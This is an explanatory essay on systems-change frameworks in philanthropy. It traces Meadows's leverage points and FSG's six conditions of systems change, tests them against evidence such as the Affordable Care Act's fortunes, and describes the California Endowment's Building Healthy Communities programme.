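# Systems-change frameworks in philanthropy: from Meadows's leverage points to funding decisions

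## Meadows's leverage points and why foundations took them up

A systems-change framework is a planning tool that helps a charitable foundation decide what to fund. Designers of these frameworks assume that a problem like homelessness persists because the conditions around it (laws, budgets, habits, beliefs) keep producing it, so a foundation that pays only to treat the effects will have to keep paying. Much of their vocabulary comes from Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In a short essay for the magazine *Whole Earth* in winter 1997, Meadows ranked what she called leverage points from weakest to strongest. These are places in a system, such as a company, a city or an economy, where a small change can produce a large change in how the whole behaves. *Nonprofit Quarterly* reprinted the essay in 2015 for people who run charities.

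### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Meadows trained at MIT under Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a method for modelling how complicated systems change over time. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of analytical methods, dates the method to his 1961 work. Practitioners look for features within a system that cause a problem or make it worse. They usually describe the system in equations and simulate it on a computer, though some only draw a diagram.

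A bank account contains all the parts that systems analysts work with. The balance is a stock, an amount that has built up and that the owner can check at any moment. Wages and spending are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and drains. If the account pays 5% interest, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year and $1,050 earns $52.50 in the next. More money brings more interest, which brings more money. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start. Analysts call a loop that amplifies change, as this one does, "positive", even when the result is bad, as with growing credit card debt. The owner creates another loop by trying to keep about $1,000 in the account. When she notices that the balance has dropped to $600, she spends less until it recovers. Analysts call this loop "negative" because it counteracts change.

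If she sees a statement only once every two months, she overspends for weeks without knowing it, gets a fright, cuts back harder than she needs to, builds up a surplus and overspends again. The delay makes a sensible habit produce these swings. Meadows had the same problem in an old London hotel, where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap and the water went from hot to cold and back to hot as she adjusted it. A pay rise would lift the owner's average balance without stopping the swings. Checking the balance on a phone every morning would stop most of them, and it costs nothing. In Meadows's terms, the pay rise changes a number, while the daily check changes an information flow, which she ranked well above numbers.

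### The list

Meadows first wrote her list of leverage points during a meeting about the new world trade rules. Increasingly annoyed at how weak the proposed controls looked beside the system itself, she walked to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene. In 1999 she published a longer version, *Leverage Points*, with twelve. The additions weren't really new, since in 1997 she had already discussed buffers and delays as exceptions within other entries and had added the power to transcend paradigms as item zero.

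| Place in 1999 | Place in 1997 | Leverage point | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (weakest) | 9 | Numbers | Taxes, subsidies, standards, the minimum wage |
| 11 | within 8 | Buffers | How big a stock is next to its flows, such as savings that cover a bad month |
| 10 | 8 | Material stocks and flows | Physical layout, such as Hungarian roads that forced cross-country traffic through Budapest |
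| 9 | within 9 | Delays | How late information or a response arrives, such as the years it takes to build a power plant |
| 8 | 7 | Counteracting loops | How strongly a system corrects itself, as a thermostat does |
| 7 | 6 | Amplifying loops | How fast something feeds on itself, such as an epidemic |
| 6 | 5 | Information flows | Who finds out what, and when |
| 5 | 4 | Rules | Incentives, punishments, constitutions |
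| 4 | 3 | Self-organization | The power of a system to build new structures, as in evolution or technical advance |
| 3 | 2 | Goals | What the whole system works towards, such as a company's drive for market share |
| 2 | 1 | Paradigm | The shared beliefs behind the goals and rules, such as "growth is good" |
| 1 (strongest) | 0 | Transcending paradigms | The ability to hold any worldview loosely |

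Meadows ranked numbers, such as tax rates, last because changing them leaves the rest of the system alone. She wrote that Congress and the president fight over taxes and spending while the national debt keeps growing, only at different speeds. She guessed that about 95% of our attention goes to numbers anyway. Replacing the people in charge mostly belongs at the bottom too, because new people in the same system get much the same result. Her exception was a leader at the very top who changes the goal of the whole system.

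In the upper part of the list, each item tends to shape the items below it. Shared beliefs shape what a society wants from its institutions. Those goals shape the rules and the flow of information, which determine which feedback loops run and how strongly. Meadows illustrated this with Forrester's saying that however a tax law is written, exemptions, cheating and constant attacks on the rules bring the real distribution of taxes close to what people consider fair. If he was right, a tax reform that doesn't change people's idea of fairness will gradually lose its effect.

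Meadows's ranking concerns how much a change achieves once it happens. A funder also has to consider how likely the change is, and Meadows warned that the higher the leverage point, the more the system resists. Suppose a campaign to shift public beliefs costs the same as a campaign to change a subsidy. Shifting beliefs would do 50 times as much good, but that campaign has a 1% chance of working, while the subsidy campaign has a 60% chance. If changing the subsidy does one unit of good, the expected gain is 0.5 units from the belief campaign and 0.6 from the subsidy campaign, so the subsidy campaign is the better choice.

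Direction also matters, because a foundation can find exactly the right place to intervene and make things worse. Forrester liked to tell how he would analyse a company, find its leverage point, and then discover that everyone there was already pushing it the wrong way. Meadows's main example was economic growth, which Forrester had identified as a leverage point using his model of the world. World leaders push for more growth to cure poverty and environmental damage, but she believed that growth was among the causes. Many economists would reject this example, but the warning doesn't depend on it. Household electricity is a smaller and better measured case. Delmas and colleagues pooled 156 published field trials, from 1975 to 2012, of attempts to save energy by giving people information. Feedback about money, along with financial incentives, led to a relative increase in energy use.

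### How much evidence stands behind the ranking

Meadows wrote that her list was "not a recipe for finding leverage points", that its order was "slithery", and that every item had exceptions. A number such as an interest rate, for example, can gain real power when it crosses a threshold that triggers something higher on the list. She said the ranking distilled decades of rigorous analysis by many people. That experience is a respectable basis for a hunch, but she did not compare interventions at different levels on the same problem to see which achieved more.

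Her best-known illustrations also look weaker now than they did in 1997. In one, which she introduced as a story that systems people tell, identical houses used 30% less electricity when the meter was in the front hall rather than the basement. The average saving across the trials that Delmas and colleagues collected was 7.4%, about a quarter as much. Those trials covered many kinds of information, not just visible meters, so the average doesn't refute the story, but it does suggest that a funder should expect much smaller savings.

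In another example, the US government required factories in 1986 to report their toxic emissions publicly, and by 1990 emissions had fallen 40% without fines or emission limits. Linda Bui later studied petroleum refineries plant by plant, taking into account the regulation of other pollutants, and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not the sole cause. In *Toxic Substances* (1994), Congress's auditors at the GAO noted a reported drop of 1.7 billion pounds since 1988 but found it difficult to tell whether the reductions were valid.

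In *Controlling complex policy problems*, Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017) tested the idea of leverage on Forrester's World Dynamics model by ranking its variables by their importance for controlling the system. The high-ranked variables had a significantly larger effect on the model's behaviour than the low-ranked ones, which supports the basic idea that some places in a system matter more than others. Steering the model to any chosen state, a far more demanding aim than most funders have, required control of 53% of its variables, which is not a small intervention. The study ranked the variables of only one model, so it provides little evidence about whether goals generally have more leverage than rules, or rules more than taxes.

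The largest attempt to apply Meadows's list to real interventions classified them but didn't test the ranking. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (2020), reviewed 301 empirical studies of food and energy systems, using a version of the list that David Abson and others had condensed to four levels. From the bottom of the list to the top, parameters (numbers, buffers and physical structure) made up 41% of the entries, feedbacks 17%, design (information, rules and self-organization) 37%, and intent (goals and paradigms) 5%. With so few studies of intent, there was little evidence of how well interventions at that level work. Lower emissions and more efficient technology came mostly from interventions on parameters, but these were the most common target, and some of the outcomes were proposed rather than measured. The findings therefore don't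 justify reversing the ranking, but they also don't support skipping the bottom of the list. The Systems Thinking Alliance reports that critics fault the framework for lacking evidence and for overemphasizing abstract, deep leverage points.

### How the idea reached foundations

Peter Senge, also at MIT, brought systems thinking from modellers to managers in the 1990s. MaRS Solutions Lab's *Living Guide to Social Innovation Labs* still uses his 1994 definition of systems thinking as a way of thinking and talking about the forces and relationships that shape how systems behave. Senge also popularised the term "mental model" for a deeply held assumption that shapes how people think, act and talk. A mental model closely resembles Meadows's paradigm, but it can belong to a single person or board of trustees.

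Trainers often teach these ideas with a picture of an iceberg. Visible events are above the water, and below it are recurring patterns, then the structures that produce them, and finally the mental models that sustain those structures. Catalyst 2030's *About Systems Change* uses such an iceberg, in which deeper changes tend to achieve more. The picture is easy to remember and roughly follows Meadows's order. But it treats the least visible things as the most powerful, while Meadows kept visibility and power separate. For example, a constitution is powerful even though it is in plain sight, and an obscure tax rule can be weak.

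The definition of systems change came from Social Innovation Generation, a Canadian partnership that the J.W. McConnell Family Foundation set up with the University of Waterloo and two other organisations, so a foundation was involved from the start. Draimin and Spitz's *Building Ecosystems for Systems Change*, written for the partnership about a session it ran with Oxfam in London in September 2014, quotes Meadows and describes root causes as the conditions that create a problem and then entrench it. In 2018 the American consultancy FSG adopted the partnership's short definition, "shifting the conditions that are holding the problem in place". Kania, Kramer and Senge (2018) built FSG's six conditions on it in *The Water of Systems Change*, and credited the iceberg and Meadows's 1999 list in a footnote. (This is the same Peter Senge.) *Confused about what systems change is?*, by the British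 charity consultancy NPC, defines the term in nearly the same words.

Foundations took up leverage points partly because, according to Kania and colleagues, they had funded many excellent programmes but rarely achieved the lasting change they wanted. Limited money is probably another reason. Even a rich foundation has little to spend compared with a government, and a small push in the right place is supposed to make up for this. A board can also discuss a ranked list in an afternoon, whereas Meadows said that she and her colleagues needed months or years to model a system before they could find its leverage points.

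But Forrester relied on modelling to find where the leverage lay in a given company and which way to push. A foundation that takes the list without the model gets the categories and has to guess the rest. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* (2023), a review of research on sustainable development, found that much of the recent literature condenses the list further, from twelve points to three or four levels.

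Meanwhile, the term "systems change" came to be used loosely. In 2019, researchers at Oxford's Skoll Centre looked at how large funders, including the Gates Foundation, used it and found seven different meanings. These included addressing root causes and scaling up, which meant expanding an organisation to reach more people in more places. Foundations had been paying for that kind of expansion long before the iceberg model of systems thinking. CISL's *Demystifying Systems Thinking*, a primer from Cambridge, acknowledges that there is no agreement on what systems change is and warns that loose use will devalue the term.

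### What a foundation decides

Whatever vocabulary it uses, a foundation has to decide which problem to work on, whom to fund, and on what terms. One that wants more children to read well by the age of eight could define the problem as a lack of tutors or as the state underfunding poor districts, and the two definitions would lead to quite different work. It could fund a tutoring charity or a parents' group that lobbies the legislature. A one-year grant tied to a project lets the foundation keep control, while five years of general operating support, which the grantee may spend as it sees fit, lets the grantee hire people and change its plans when another party takes over the legislature.

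The foundation also has to decide when to stop. Kania and colleagues wrote that foundations often impose arbitrary time horizons, which come from their own governance processes rather than from an understanding of the system. For example, a board that reviews its strategy every three years will tend to assume that problems take three years to solve.

Judging results is harder still. A tutoring charity can count children and test scores, but a parents' group may lose votes for four years before it wins one. The Tamarack Institute, a Canadian organisation that trains community groups, observes that many social innovators and their evaluators struggle to say which system they want to change and what they mean by results. One funder in Mount Royal University's *Systems Thinking in Philanthropy and Innovation* accepts that it does not always have specific results to look for. That may be right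 for some grants, but a foundation that never says what it is looking for will find it hard to know when to stop funding.

### Telling a change from a new label

Judging whether a framework made a difference at a particular foundation involves three questions: whether funding decisions changed, whether the framework caused the change, and whether results improved. These questions apply equally to a health programme in California and a fund for work on artificial intelligence, and the answer can easily be yes to one and no to the next.

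The main thing to rule out is relabelling, which means describing existing grants in a new framework's language without changing what the foundation funds, whom it funds or on what terms. When "systems change" can mean scaling up, almost any grant can truthfully be given that label. Suppose the reading foundation adopts a framework, trains its staff, draws a map of the school system and renames its literacy programme "transforming the conditions for learning". If the same tutoring charities then receive the same one-year project grants, the foundation has relabelled its grants, even if everyone involved is sincere.

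The grant records are therefore better evidence than the strategy document. Kania and colleagues argue in another footnote that people's stated assumptions can differ from the ones they act on, so an observer can only infer a shift in mental models from visible things such as policies, practices and the flow of resources. For a foundation, the flow of resources is its grants. A real change would show up as money moving to a different kind of organisation, longer or freer terms, or grantees gaining a say in decisions. Grants that end are especially strong evidence, because dropping an old partner is unpleasant and few foundations would do it just to match new vocabulary. A list of grantees isn't enough to judge by, because a foundation that keeps every grantee but moves them all from project money to general operating support has changed a good deal.

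It is harder to show that a framework caused a change in a foundation's funding than to show that the funding changed. Foundations shift course for many reasons, including a new president, a recession or a trend across the whole field. A president who already wants to fund parents' groups may also hire consultants who recommend doing so, in which case the framework is a by-product of the decision. Good evidence would be a dated memo or board minute in which staff used the framework to reject something they would otherwise have funded. A comparison with similar foundations that never adopted the framework would also help. An interview in which staff say the framework transformed their thinking is weak evidence, for the reason Kania and colleagues gave.

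Systems-change funding works if it leaves people better off than the old way of giving would have. A new law or a larger public budget is a step towards that, but the foundation's grantee may have been one of forty groups that lobbied for it. Change is also slow, so an honest evaluator will often have to report that it is too early to tell. The best protection is a theory of change with dates, which states how and when an activity should lead to an outcome. If the reading foundation wrote down in its first year what it expected to see by the fifth, outsiders can check whether it happened.

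## The six conditions of systems change

FSG, the consultancy behind the best-known of these tools, advises foundations, companies, charities and governments on strategy and evaluation. John Kania, then its global managing director, and Mark Kramer, one of its founders, wrote *The Water of Systems Change* with Peter Senge. The title comes from a story about a fish that doesn't know what water is. For a foundation, the water is everything around the programmes it funds, such as laws, market forces and attitudes, which staff may have stopped noticing.

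Kania and Kramer were already known for "collective impact", an approach they set out in 2011 in which organisations working separately on the same problem agree on shared goals and measures and coordinate what they do. Kania and colleagues give the example of the Road Map Project, which brought together school districts, funders, colleges and activists in south Seattle and its suburbs. They say the work contributed to a big rise in high school graduation. But residents complained that they had too little say, and the gaps between racial groups were not closing. The powerful figures who had led the project eventually stepped aside for a team drawn from the communities. Better relationships between organisations had not changed who was in charge, and the 2018 framework lists relationships and power as separate conditions.

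### Six conditions on three levels

Kania and colleagues name six conditions that typically hold a social or environmental problem in place. The examples in this table come from FSG's *The Water of Systems Change Action Learning Exercise*, a worksheet for groups that have read the paper.

| Level | Condition | What it covers | Example in a school system | Example inside a foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
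| Explicit | Policies | The rules, regulations and priorities of governments and organisations | School discipline rules | Grant cycles that don't match the pace of change |
| Explicit | Practices | What organisations do about the problem, including their procedures and informal habits | Teachers unprepared for diverse classrooms | Calls for proposals that favour certain organisations |
| Explicit | Resource flows | The distribution of money, people, knowledge, information and assets such as infrastructure | Grassroots groups starved of resources | Too little spending on learning and evaluation |
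| Semi-explicit | Relationships and connections | How well people in the system communicate, especially when their histories and views differ | Tension between parents and teachers | Departments that work in isolation |
| Semi-explicit | Power dynamics | Who has authority and influence, formal or informal | Students with no voice in district decisions | A board and staff who aren't candid with each other |
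| Implicit | Mental models | Deeply held beliefs and ways of working that people take for granted | The assumption that certain students can't learn | Ideas about evaluation that ignore complexity |

The paper's diagram is an inverted triangle, with the three explicit conditions in the wide top row, relationships and power in the middle, and mental models at the bottom tip. From top to bottom, the conditions get harder to see and, according to the paper, better able to transform the system. They also affect one another. For example, new beliefs among residents and legislators may lead to a new law, and bad relationships can stop a good teaching method from spreading.

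How visible a condition is depends on who is looking. Kania and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing sexual harassment at work, where the unspoken norms were obvious to those who suffered from them and much less so to everyone else. A belief that a foundation's staff would call implicit may be one its grantees run into every week.

The paper's main claim is that changes in the top row can have powerful effects but are unlikely to last without work on the other two levels. European politicians, for example, let in more refugees and paid for their resettlement without winning over their citizens, and the backlash threatened to reverse the policy. The paper's example of same-sex marriage in America fits the claim less well. Campaigners made little progress with arguments about equal rights, so they argued instead that two people in love should be able to marry, which most people already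 believed. Views of marriage did eventually change, but the campaigners changed them by attaching their cause to an existing mental model, which is probably easier than building a new one.

*The Water of Systems Change* also asks foundations to examine themselves, because the same six conditions exist inside a foundation and limit what it can achieve outside. It says that funders cannot support efforts that run counter to their own mental models. "Cannot" is too strong, since boards sometimes back work they have doubts about, but a board that blames children's poor reading on lazy parents is unlikely to fund a parents' group.

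The Stuart Foundation, an education funder in San Francisco, tried this kind of self-examination. Its president, Jonathan Raymond, arrived in 2014, decided that he and his staff lacked the skills for systems change, and spent six months building them with outside help. Grantees said in a survey that the staff didn't know them well, so the staff worked on listening, with regular retreats and coaching. In 2016 the foundation became the lead funder of a new institute that trains school superintendents, charity managers and state officials to work together. Raymond says about 90% of the foundation's partners and grantees have attended at least one session. The staff's training plausibly explains why the foundation funded something new, though the evidence is mostly Raymond's account. The six conditions can't explain it, because FSG didn't publish them until 2018. Kania and colleagues don't report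 whether students were better off.

### The Affordable Care Act, level by level

The paper's main example of a change that stopped at the top row is the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law Congress passed in 2010 under President Obama. The Act expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and set up marketplaces where people buy private insurance, usually with a tax credit that covers part of the price.

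Kania and colleagues consider the Affordable Care Act a huge success at the first level. It was one of the largest shifts in policy and resources in decades, gave millions of people access to health care, and created new financial incentives that made providers more accountable for their patients' health. The share of Americans under 65 without insurance fell from more than 18% in 2010 to nearly 10% by 2016, according to Fortune (2026).

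"The Water of Systems Change" found less progress at the second level. Health providers and community organisations had begun to work together more closely, but relationships among providers, insurers, drug companies and patients had not changed much. Corporate lobbyists, parties and legislators had not lost power to patient advocates. At the third level, the Act's supporters had failed because they never convincingly explained to the public why uninsured people deserve care or how wider coverage helps everyone. The paper concluded that the Act's achievements remained at risk.

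After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016, the House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and the Senate came within one vote of gutting critical parts of it (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022, *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*). Congress did end the individual mandate, which had required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty.

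"At risk" is a weak prediction because it includes no date and no estimate of how much the country would lose. Most of the gains survived the next seven years. The uninsured share of under-65s rose to between 11% and 12% during Trump's first term and fell again in the pandemic, when the government took steps to preserve coverage. According to the CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), 8.3% of Americans of all ages had no insurance in 2025, compared with 9.2% in 2021. Marketplace enrolment reached a record 21.8 million in February 2025, helped by larger tax credits that Congress had temporarily introduced in 2021.

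Those larger credits expired at the end of 2025. A year after the record, enrolment was down 12%, to 19.2 million, according to *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. The average premium payment, after credits, had risen 58%. More people were still enrolled than before the larger credits began. But Scripps News' *Obamacare sign-ups open with new eligibility rules, higher rates* (2026) reported that sign-ups for 2027 opened with higher costs, fewer plans and stricter eligibility rules.

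Larger losses are probably coming. In 2025 Congress passed a budget law that included cuts to Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this law will leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034, and that the expired credits will bring the total to more than 14 million, according to KFF's *How Will the 2025 Reconciliation Law Affect the Uninsured Rate*. The Act has survived but eroded badly, so Kania and colleagues were right to call it vulnerable.

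### Were beliefs the weak point?

Their explanation looks weaker than their warning. If the Act was vulnerable because the public never accepted the case for it, it should have lost ground when it was unpopular. But more people have viewed it favourably than unfavourably ever since the repeal attempt of 2017, according to KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024, since updated). KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026) reports that 61% viewed it favourably in March 2026, including 90% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans.

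The expired credits were more popular than the Act itself. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, about three quarters of the public, including half of Republicans, told KFF that Congress should extend them. Congress let them lapse, and two-thirds of the public later told KFF that this was wrong. Since most people already supported extending the credits, this looks more like a problem of power, on the second level, than one of public belief.

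Kania and colleagues could fairly reply that they were also talking about the mental models of lawmakers and corporate leaders, and that liking a tax credit is shallower than believing that everyone deserves health care. But the Act can't really test their theory, because they judge shifts in mental models by visible results such as policies. If Congress drops the credits, the theory implies that beliefs hadn't shifted enough, and if Congress renews them, it implies that they had.

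A simpler explanation for the lost credits comes from the top row. Repealing the Act required a vote in Congress, but the larger credits would expire if Congress did nothing. If an advocacy group had won permanent credits in 2021, opponents would have had a much harder job. This doesn't explain everything, since Congress did vote for the Medicaid cuts. Money alone also made a visible difference. New Mexico was the only state to fully replace the lost credits with its own funds, and the only one where enrolment grew, by 14%. KFF cautions that states differ in other ways, but the nine states that offered their own subsidies all did better than the national average.

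There is also good evidence that the Act changed people's beliefs, the opposite direction of influence from the one FSG emphasises. Because only some states expanded Medicaid, the political scientists Sances and Clinton could compare changes in opinion between states that did and states that didn't, using nearly 300,000 survey responses. Expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the Act and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. The effect was strongest among the people most likely to benefit and hardly varied by party. Hosek's *Support for the ACA Among its Beneficiaries May Secure its Future* found that people who enrolled through the marketplaces came to view the Act more favourably, while uninsured people in states that refused to expand Medicaid became less supportive.

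These effects are small, and in the Act's early years party loyalty mostly outweighed them. The threat of repeal later strengthened them. Mettler and colleagues surveyed the same people five times between 2010 and 2018 and found that the threat raised support among people on low incomes and people who hadn't previously noticed that the law affected them. They attribute this to people paying more attention to a benefit, and valuing it more, when they are about to lose it. The Republican campaign for repeal may therefore have raised public support for the Act more than its supporters' messaging did.

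For a funder, this leaves open which conditions to work on first. Sometimes the cheapest way to change what people believe about a benefit is to get it to them first. Kania and colleagues allow for this by saying that the six conditions interact, but their advice to concentrate on the less visible conditions suggests starting with beliefs. They also write that systems change makes it impossible to determine cause and effect in the traditional way, but Sances and Clinton were able to do so for one important link because the states had made different choices.

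### How the conditions compare with Meadows's list

Kania and colleagues credit Meadows's list but don't say which of her leverage points each condition corresponds to. The matches in this table are therefore an interpretation, and others could reasonably place a few differently.

| Meadows's leverage point (place in 1999) | Nearest of the six conditions | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers (12) | Policies or resource flows | Well: a tax rate is a policy, a budget is a resource flow |
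| Buffers (11) | None | A charity's savings could count as a resource, but the framework doesn't ask how large they are next to its spending |
| Material stocks and flows (10) | Resource flows | Partly, through the mention of infrastructure |
| Delays (9) | None | Slow grant cycles appear in the worksheet, as a policy |
| Counteracting loops (8) | None | The paper says that conditions can counteract each other, but has no place to record how |
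| Amplifying loops (7) | None | The same, for conditions that reinforce each other |
| Information flows (6) | Resource flows | Information shares an entry with money and staff |
| Rules (5) | Policies | Well, but at the level the authors consider least transformative |
| Self-organization (4) | None | Power dynamics comes closest, since it covers who may make decisions |
| Goals (3) | No separate entry | Partly under policies, as "priorities", and partly under mental models |
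| Paradigm (2) | Mental models | Well |
| Transcending paradigms (1) | None | The call for foundations to question their own assumptions is similar in spirit |

Most of what the six conditions leave out comes from the middle of Meadows's list, which describes how a system behaves over time. Health insurance shows why that behavior matters. When premiums rise, healthy people are the most likely to drop their coverage. The people who remain are sicker on average and cost more to insure, so insurers raise premiums again, and more healthy people leave. The Affordable Care Act's individual mandate was meant to weaken this amplifying loop by keeping healthy people insured, and many of the Act's supporters feared for the marketplaces when Congress ended the mandate.

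The marketplaces survived, probably in large part because of the tax credits. KFF notes that people with a credit were largely protected when insurers raised their prices. Healthy customers won't leave over a price rise they don't feel, so the credits weakened the loop as well as making insurance affordable. A team working with the six conditions would correctly list the individual mandate under policies and the tax credits under resource flows, but the framework wouldn't prompt them to ask what happens to one when Congress removes the other.

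Meadows placed rules seven places above numbers because a number adjusts a system, while a rule can change what people in it are allowed or rewarded to do. FSG's top row contains both. A change in the size of a subsidy and a new constitutional right to schooling would both go under policies or resource flows, with nothing to show that one might matter more. Information, similarly, shares an entry with money, so a team can write "not enough funding" under resource flows and move on without asking who finds out what, and when.

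FSG made power and relationships separate conditions. Meadows discussed who has power over the rules, but her list has no entry for either. These two may be the most useful of the six conditions for a foundation. A foundation can readily introduce two agencies that don't speak to each other, as one did in the Los Angeles housing case that the paper describes, or hand some of its own decisions to grantees, whereas few foundations can alter an amplifying loop in the insurance market.

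### What the ranking can tell a funder

Like the iceberg, and unlike Meadows's list, the FSG triangle presents the least visible conditions as the most powerful. The paper's opening summary calls the less explicit conditions "more powerful", but a footnote qualifies the claim. According to the footnote, mental models are not necessarily "more causative" than the other conditions, though people who want change are much less likely to shift something like policy without shifting mental models too.

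The most sensible way to reconcile these statements is that a change in mental models is usually necessary for lasting change but has no special strength of its own. Suppose that a new law on reading lessons will last only if parents and teachers believe in it, the coalition behind it holds together, and the state keeps funding it. Suppose also that the chances of these are 90%, 30% and 80%, and that they are independent. The law then has about a 22% chance of lasting (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8). A publicity campaign that made belief certain would raise this to 24%, while raising the coalition's chance of holding together from 30% to 50% would raise it to 36%. Belief is as necessary as the coalition, but the coalition is the weakest condition, so the grant should go to strengthening it. In another state, the weakest condition could easily be belief.

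If that reading is right, the triangle's order can't help a foundation choose between two grants. The foundation has to find out which condition is weakest in its own case, and then what improving it would cost. Lebus and Jeanneret, who work at FSG, make a similar point when they write that a focus on mental models is particularly relevant where key people's assumptions are stalling progress. But in the same article they call a shift in mental models "a prerequisite" for systems change, a stronger claim than any in the 2018 footnote. Simon Fraser University's *Six Conditions of Systems Change*, a short summary of the framework, describes mental models as key drivers and omits the footnote's qualification.

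It can also be hard to say which level a grant belongs to. FSG helped set up a youth justice project in Douglas County, Nebraska, that taught the police officers stationed in schools about the teenage brain and had them meet school administrators and probation officers every week. FSG's *How Evaluation Supports Systems Change* reports that within a year these officers made 22% fewer felony arrests and 41% fewer misdemeanour arrests. There is no comparison with other counties, so some of the fall may have had other causes. FSG saw the result as an opportunity to work on relationships and mental models. Yet training and weekly meetings are practices, which belong in the top row. A foundation could truthfully place the same grant on any of the three levels, which makes relabelling easy.

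### The exercise, step by step

FSG's worksheet guides a group through the six conditions in three to four hours, preferably with a facilitator and participants who see the problem from different positions. For example, the foundation that wants children to read well by age eight might gather its education staff, two teachers, a parent and a school district official.

A group using the framework begins by writing down the issue and the outcomes it hopes to see in five years. FSG asks for outcomes on the scale of the whole problem, which it notes would probably take more than expanding one programme. The group might write that nine in ten children in the district will read at the expected level. The next page has a box for each condition, where the group records what is holding the problem in place. It might write under resource flows that the poorest schools have the fewest reading specialists,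 under power that parents have no say in the district's budget, and under mental models that some teachers expect little of children from poor homes. A second page has six more boxes for possible strategies and the people who would need to take part. A campaign for a fairer funding formula might go under policies, and support for a parents' group under power.

The group then answers similar questions about how its own members and the foundation contribute to the problem. The staff might admit that one-year grants make it impossible for a tutoring charity to keep good tutors, and suggest three-year grants instead. FSG expects people to be tempted to skip this part and urges them not to. This part is the most likely to affect grants directly, because the foundation can lengthen its own grants without having to persuade a legislature.

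By the end of the exercise, the group has filled in 24 boxes, half about the outside world and half about itself. None of the boxes is for what a strategy would cost, how likely it is to work, how much good it would do or what evidence supports it. The strategy pages are headed "activating leverage points", but anything the group writes there counts as a leverage point. The exercise has no step for comparing how much intervening in different places would achieve, or for choosing one grant over another.

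FSG calls the worksheet's results hypotheses and advises the group to investigate the most important ones, but gives no method for deciding which those are. In FSG's *New Resource*, the post that introduced the exercise, Kania writes that the tool is "not intended to provide prescriptive answers". He says it is meant to help people think about everything that may have to change, and reports that users found it helpful for this. That isn't independent evidence, because FSG had tried the tool with several of its own clients and the post ends with a link to its paid services. But the defence is reasonable. A foundation can't choose an option it hasn't thought of, and one that has only ever funded tutoring may never have considered the parents' group.

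Wider attention must still lead to different decisions, and some funders doubt that it often does. Rose, Seelos and Farley, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describe a frank discussion among senior people in philanthropy and international development. Participants worried that organisations could adopt the language of systems change while keeping their old habits of urgency, measurement and control. One problem they listed was that a fascination with systems-thinking tools may hide an unwillingness to change.

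FSG's worksheet makes it too easy to avoid the question of cuts, because foundation staff can fill in all 24 boxes without discussing what to stop funding. FSG advises a foundation that already has a strategy to compare it with the results of the exercise and ask what is missing that it might add, but the worksheet has no question about what to drop. With a fixed budget, the reading foundation can pay for the parents' group only by cutting something else, perhaps a tutoring charity it has supported for ten years.

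## Building Healthy Communities in California

The longest case in *The Water of Systems Change* is Building Healthy Communities, a programme that the California Endowment ran from 2010 to 2020 in 14 of the state's most disadvantaged communities. The Endowment is California's largest private health foundation and dates from 1996, when the insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company. It promised $1 billion and spent $1.75 billion, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How The California Endowment Has Evolved*. Other counts put the total closer to $1.8 billion, across more than 10,000 grants and investments.

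*What Does It Take?* (Brown, David and Sharma, 2020) traces the programme back to 2007. The Endowment was under growing pressure to show what its grants achieved overall, and its leaders proposed to concentrate money in a few places while campaigning for better policies across the state. Before the board approved the idea that year, staff explained how it would affect grantees that would lose funding. This was probably the biggest change the Endowment made in whom it funded, and it came 11 years before FSG published the six conditions.

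### The first plan and the objections to it

The programme began with "four big results": a regular source of health care for every child, an end to the rise in childhood obesity, better school attendance and less youth violence. Below these were ten more specific outcomes, such as wider health coverage and healthier neighbourhoods. The Endowment also had a logic model, a diagram that links a programme's activities step by step to their intended results. *Strategic Review* (Preskill, Mack et al., 2013) lists five "drivers of change" meant to produce these results: youth leadership, resident power, collaboration, partnerships and a new public narrative about health. Resident power was therefore in the plan from early on, as one of several ways to achieve the results.

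Residents and local groups objected almost at once. Williams-Pulfer (2023), in *Evolution not Revolution*, a history of the programme's evaluation work, reports that they found the Endowment's idea of health too narrow and its logic model too rigid for 14 very different places. One evaluator recalled that people in Kern County fetched water from a tap in the park because farming had contaminated their own supply. Local groups also resented the reporting forms, which seemed to collect what the board wanted to hear about and little that they could use. The history's publisher, the Center for Evaluation Innovation, had worked for the Endowment on the programme but had no obvious reason to exaggerate these complaints. The Endowment's chief learning officer later wrote that the foundation had made a mistake by deciding internally what communities needed.

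But some board members wanted to see healthier populations. Jim Keddy, who ran learning and evaluation from 2011 to 2015, remembered them pounding the table and asking, "What are we getting for our money?" He had to explain that improving health would take years.

The Endowment responded to these pressures by repeatedly rewriting its framework. Between 2010 and 2015 it sent the 14 communities at least six versions, including the ten outcomes, the four big results, three campaigns, the drivers of change and a list called the Transformative 12. Each built on the one before and replaced it. Local groups that had complained about having to fit into a foundation's framework had to keep learning new ones.

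### FSG's review of 2013

Three years in, the Endowment decided to "hit the pause button" and hired FSG to assess the programme. FSG's reviewers, Preskill and colleagues, collected most of their evidence between April and October 2013, through interviews, focus groups and case studies. They found that community organising was growing and that young people had many ways to take part. But the Endowment's local and statewide departments worked largely independently of each other, so a problem that residents raised in one town had no clear route to the people lobbying in Sacramento.

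The Endowment had never said how much of the work residents should lead. When its priorities clashed with theirs, local staff didn't know which came first. Some staff sided with residents against charities and public officials, and some officials felt alienated when organisers paid by the Endowment began campaigning against them. There were also worries that young campaigners were giving time to meetings that they might have needed for school or finding work. Preskill and colleagues asked the Endowment to be explicit about whose voice mattered most.

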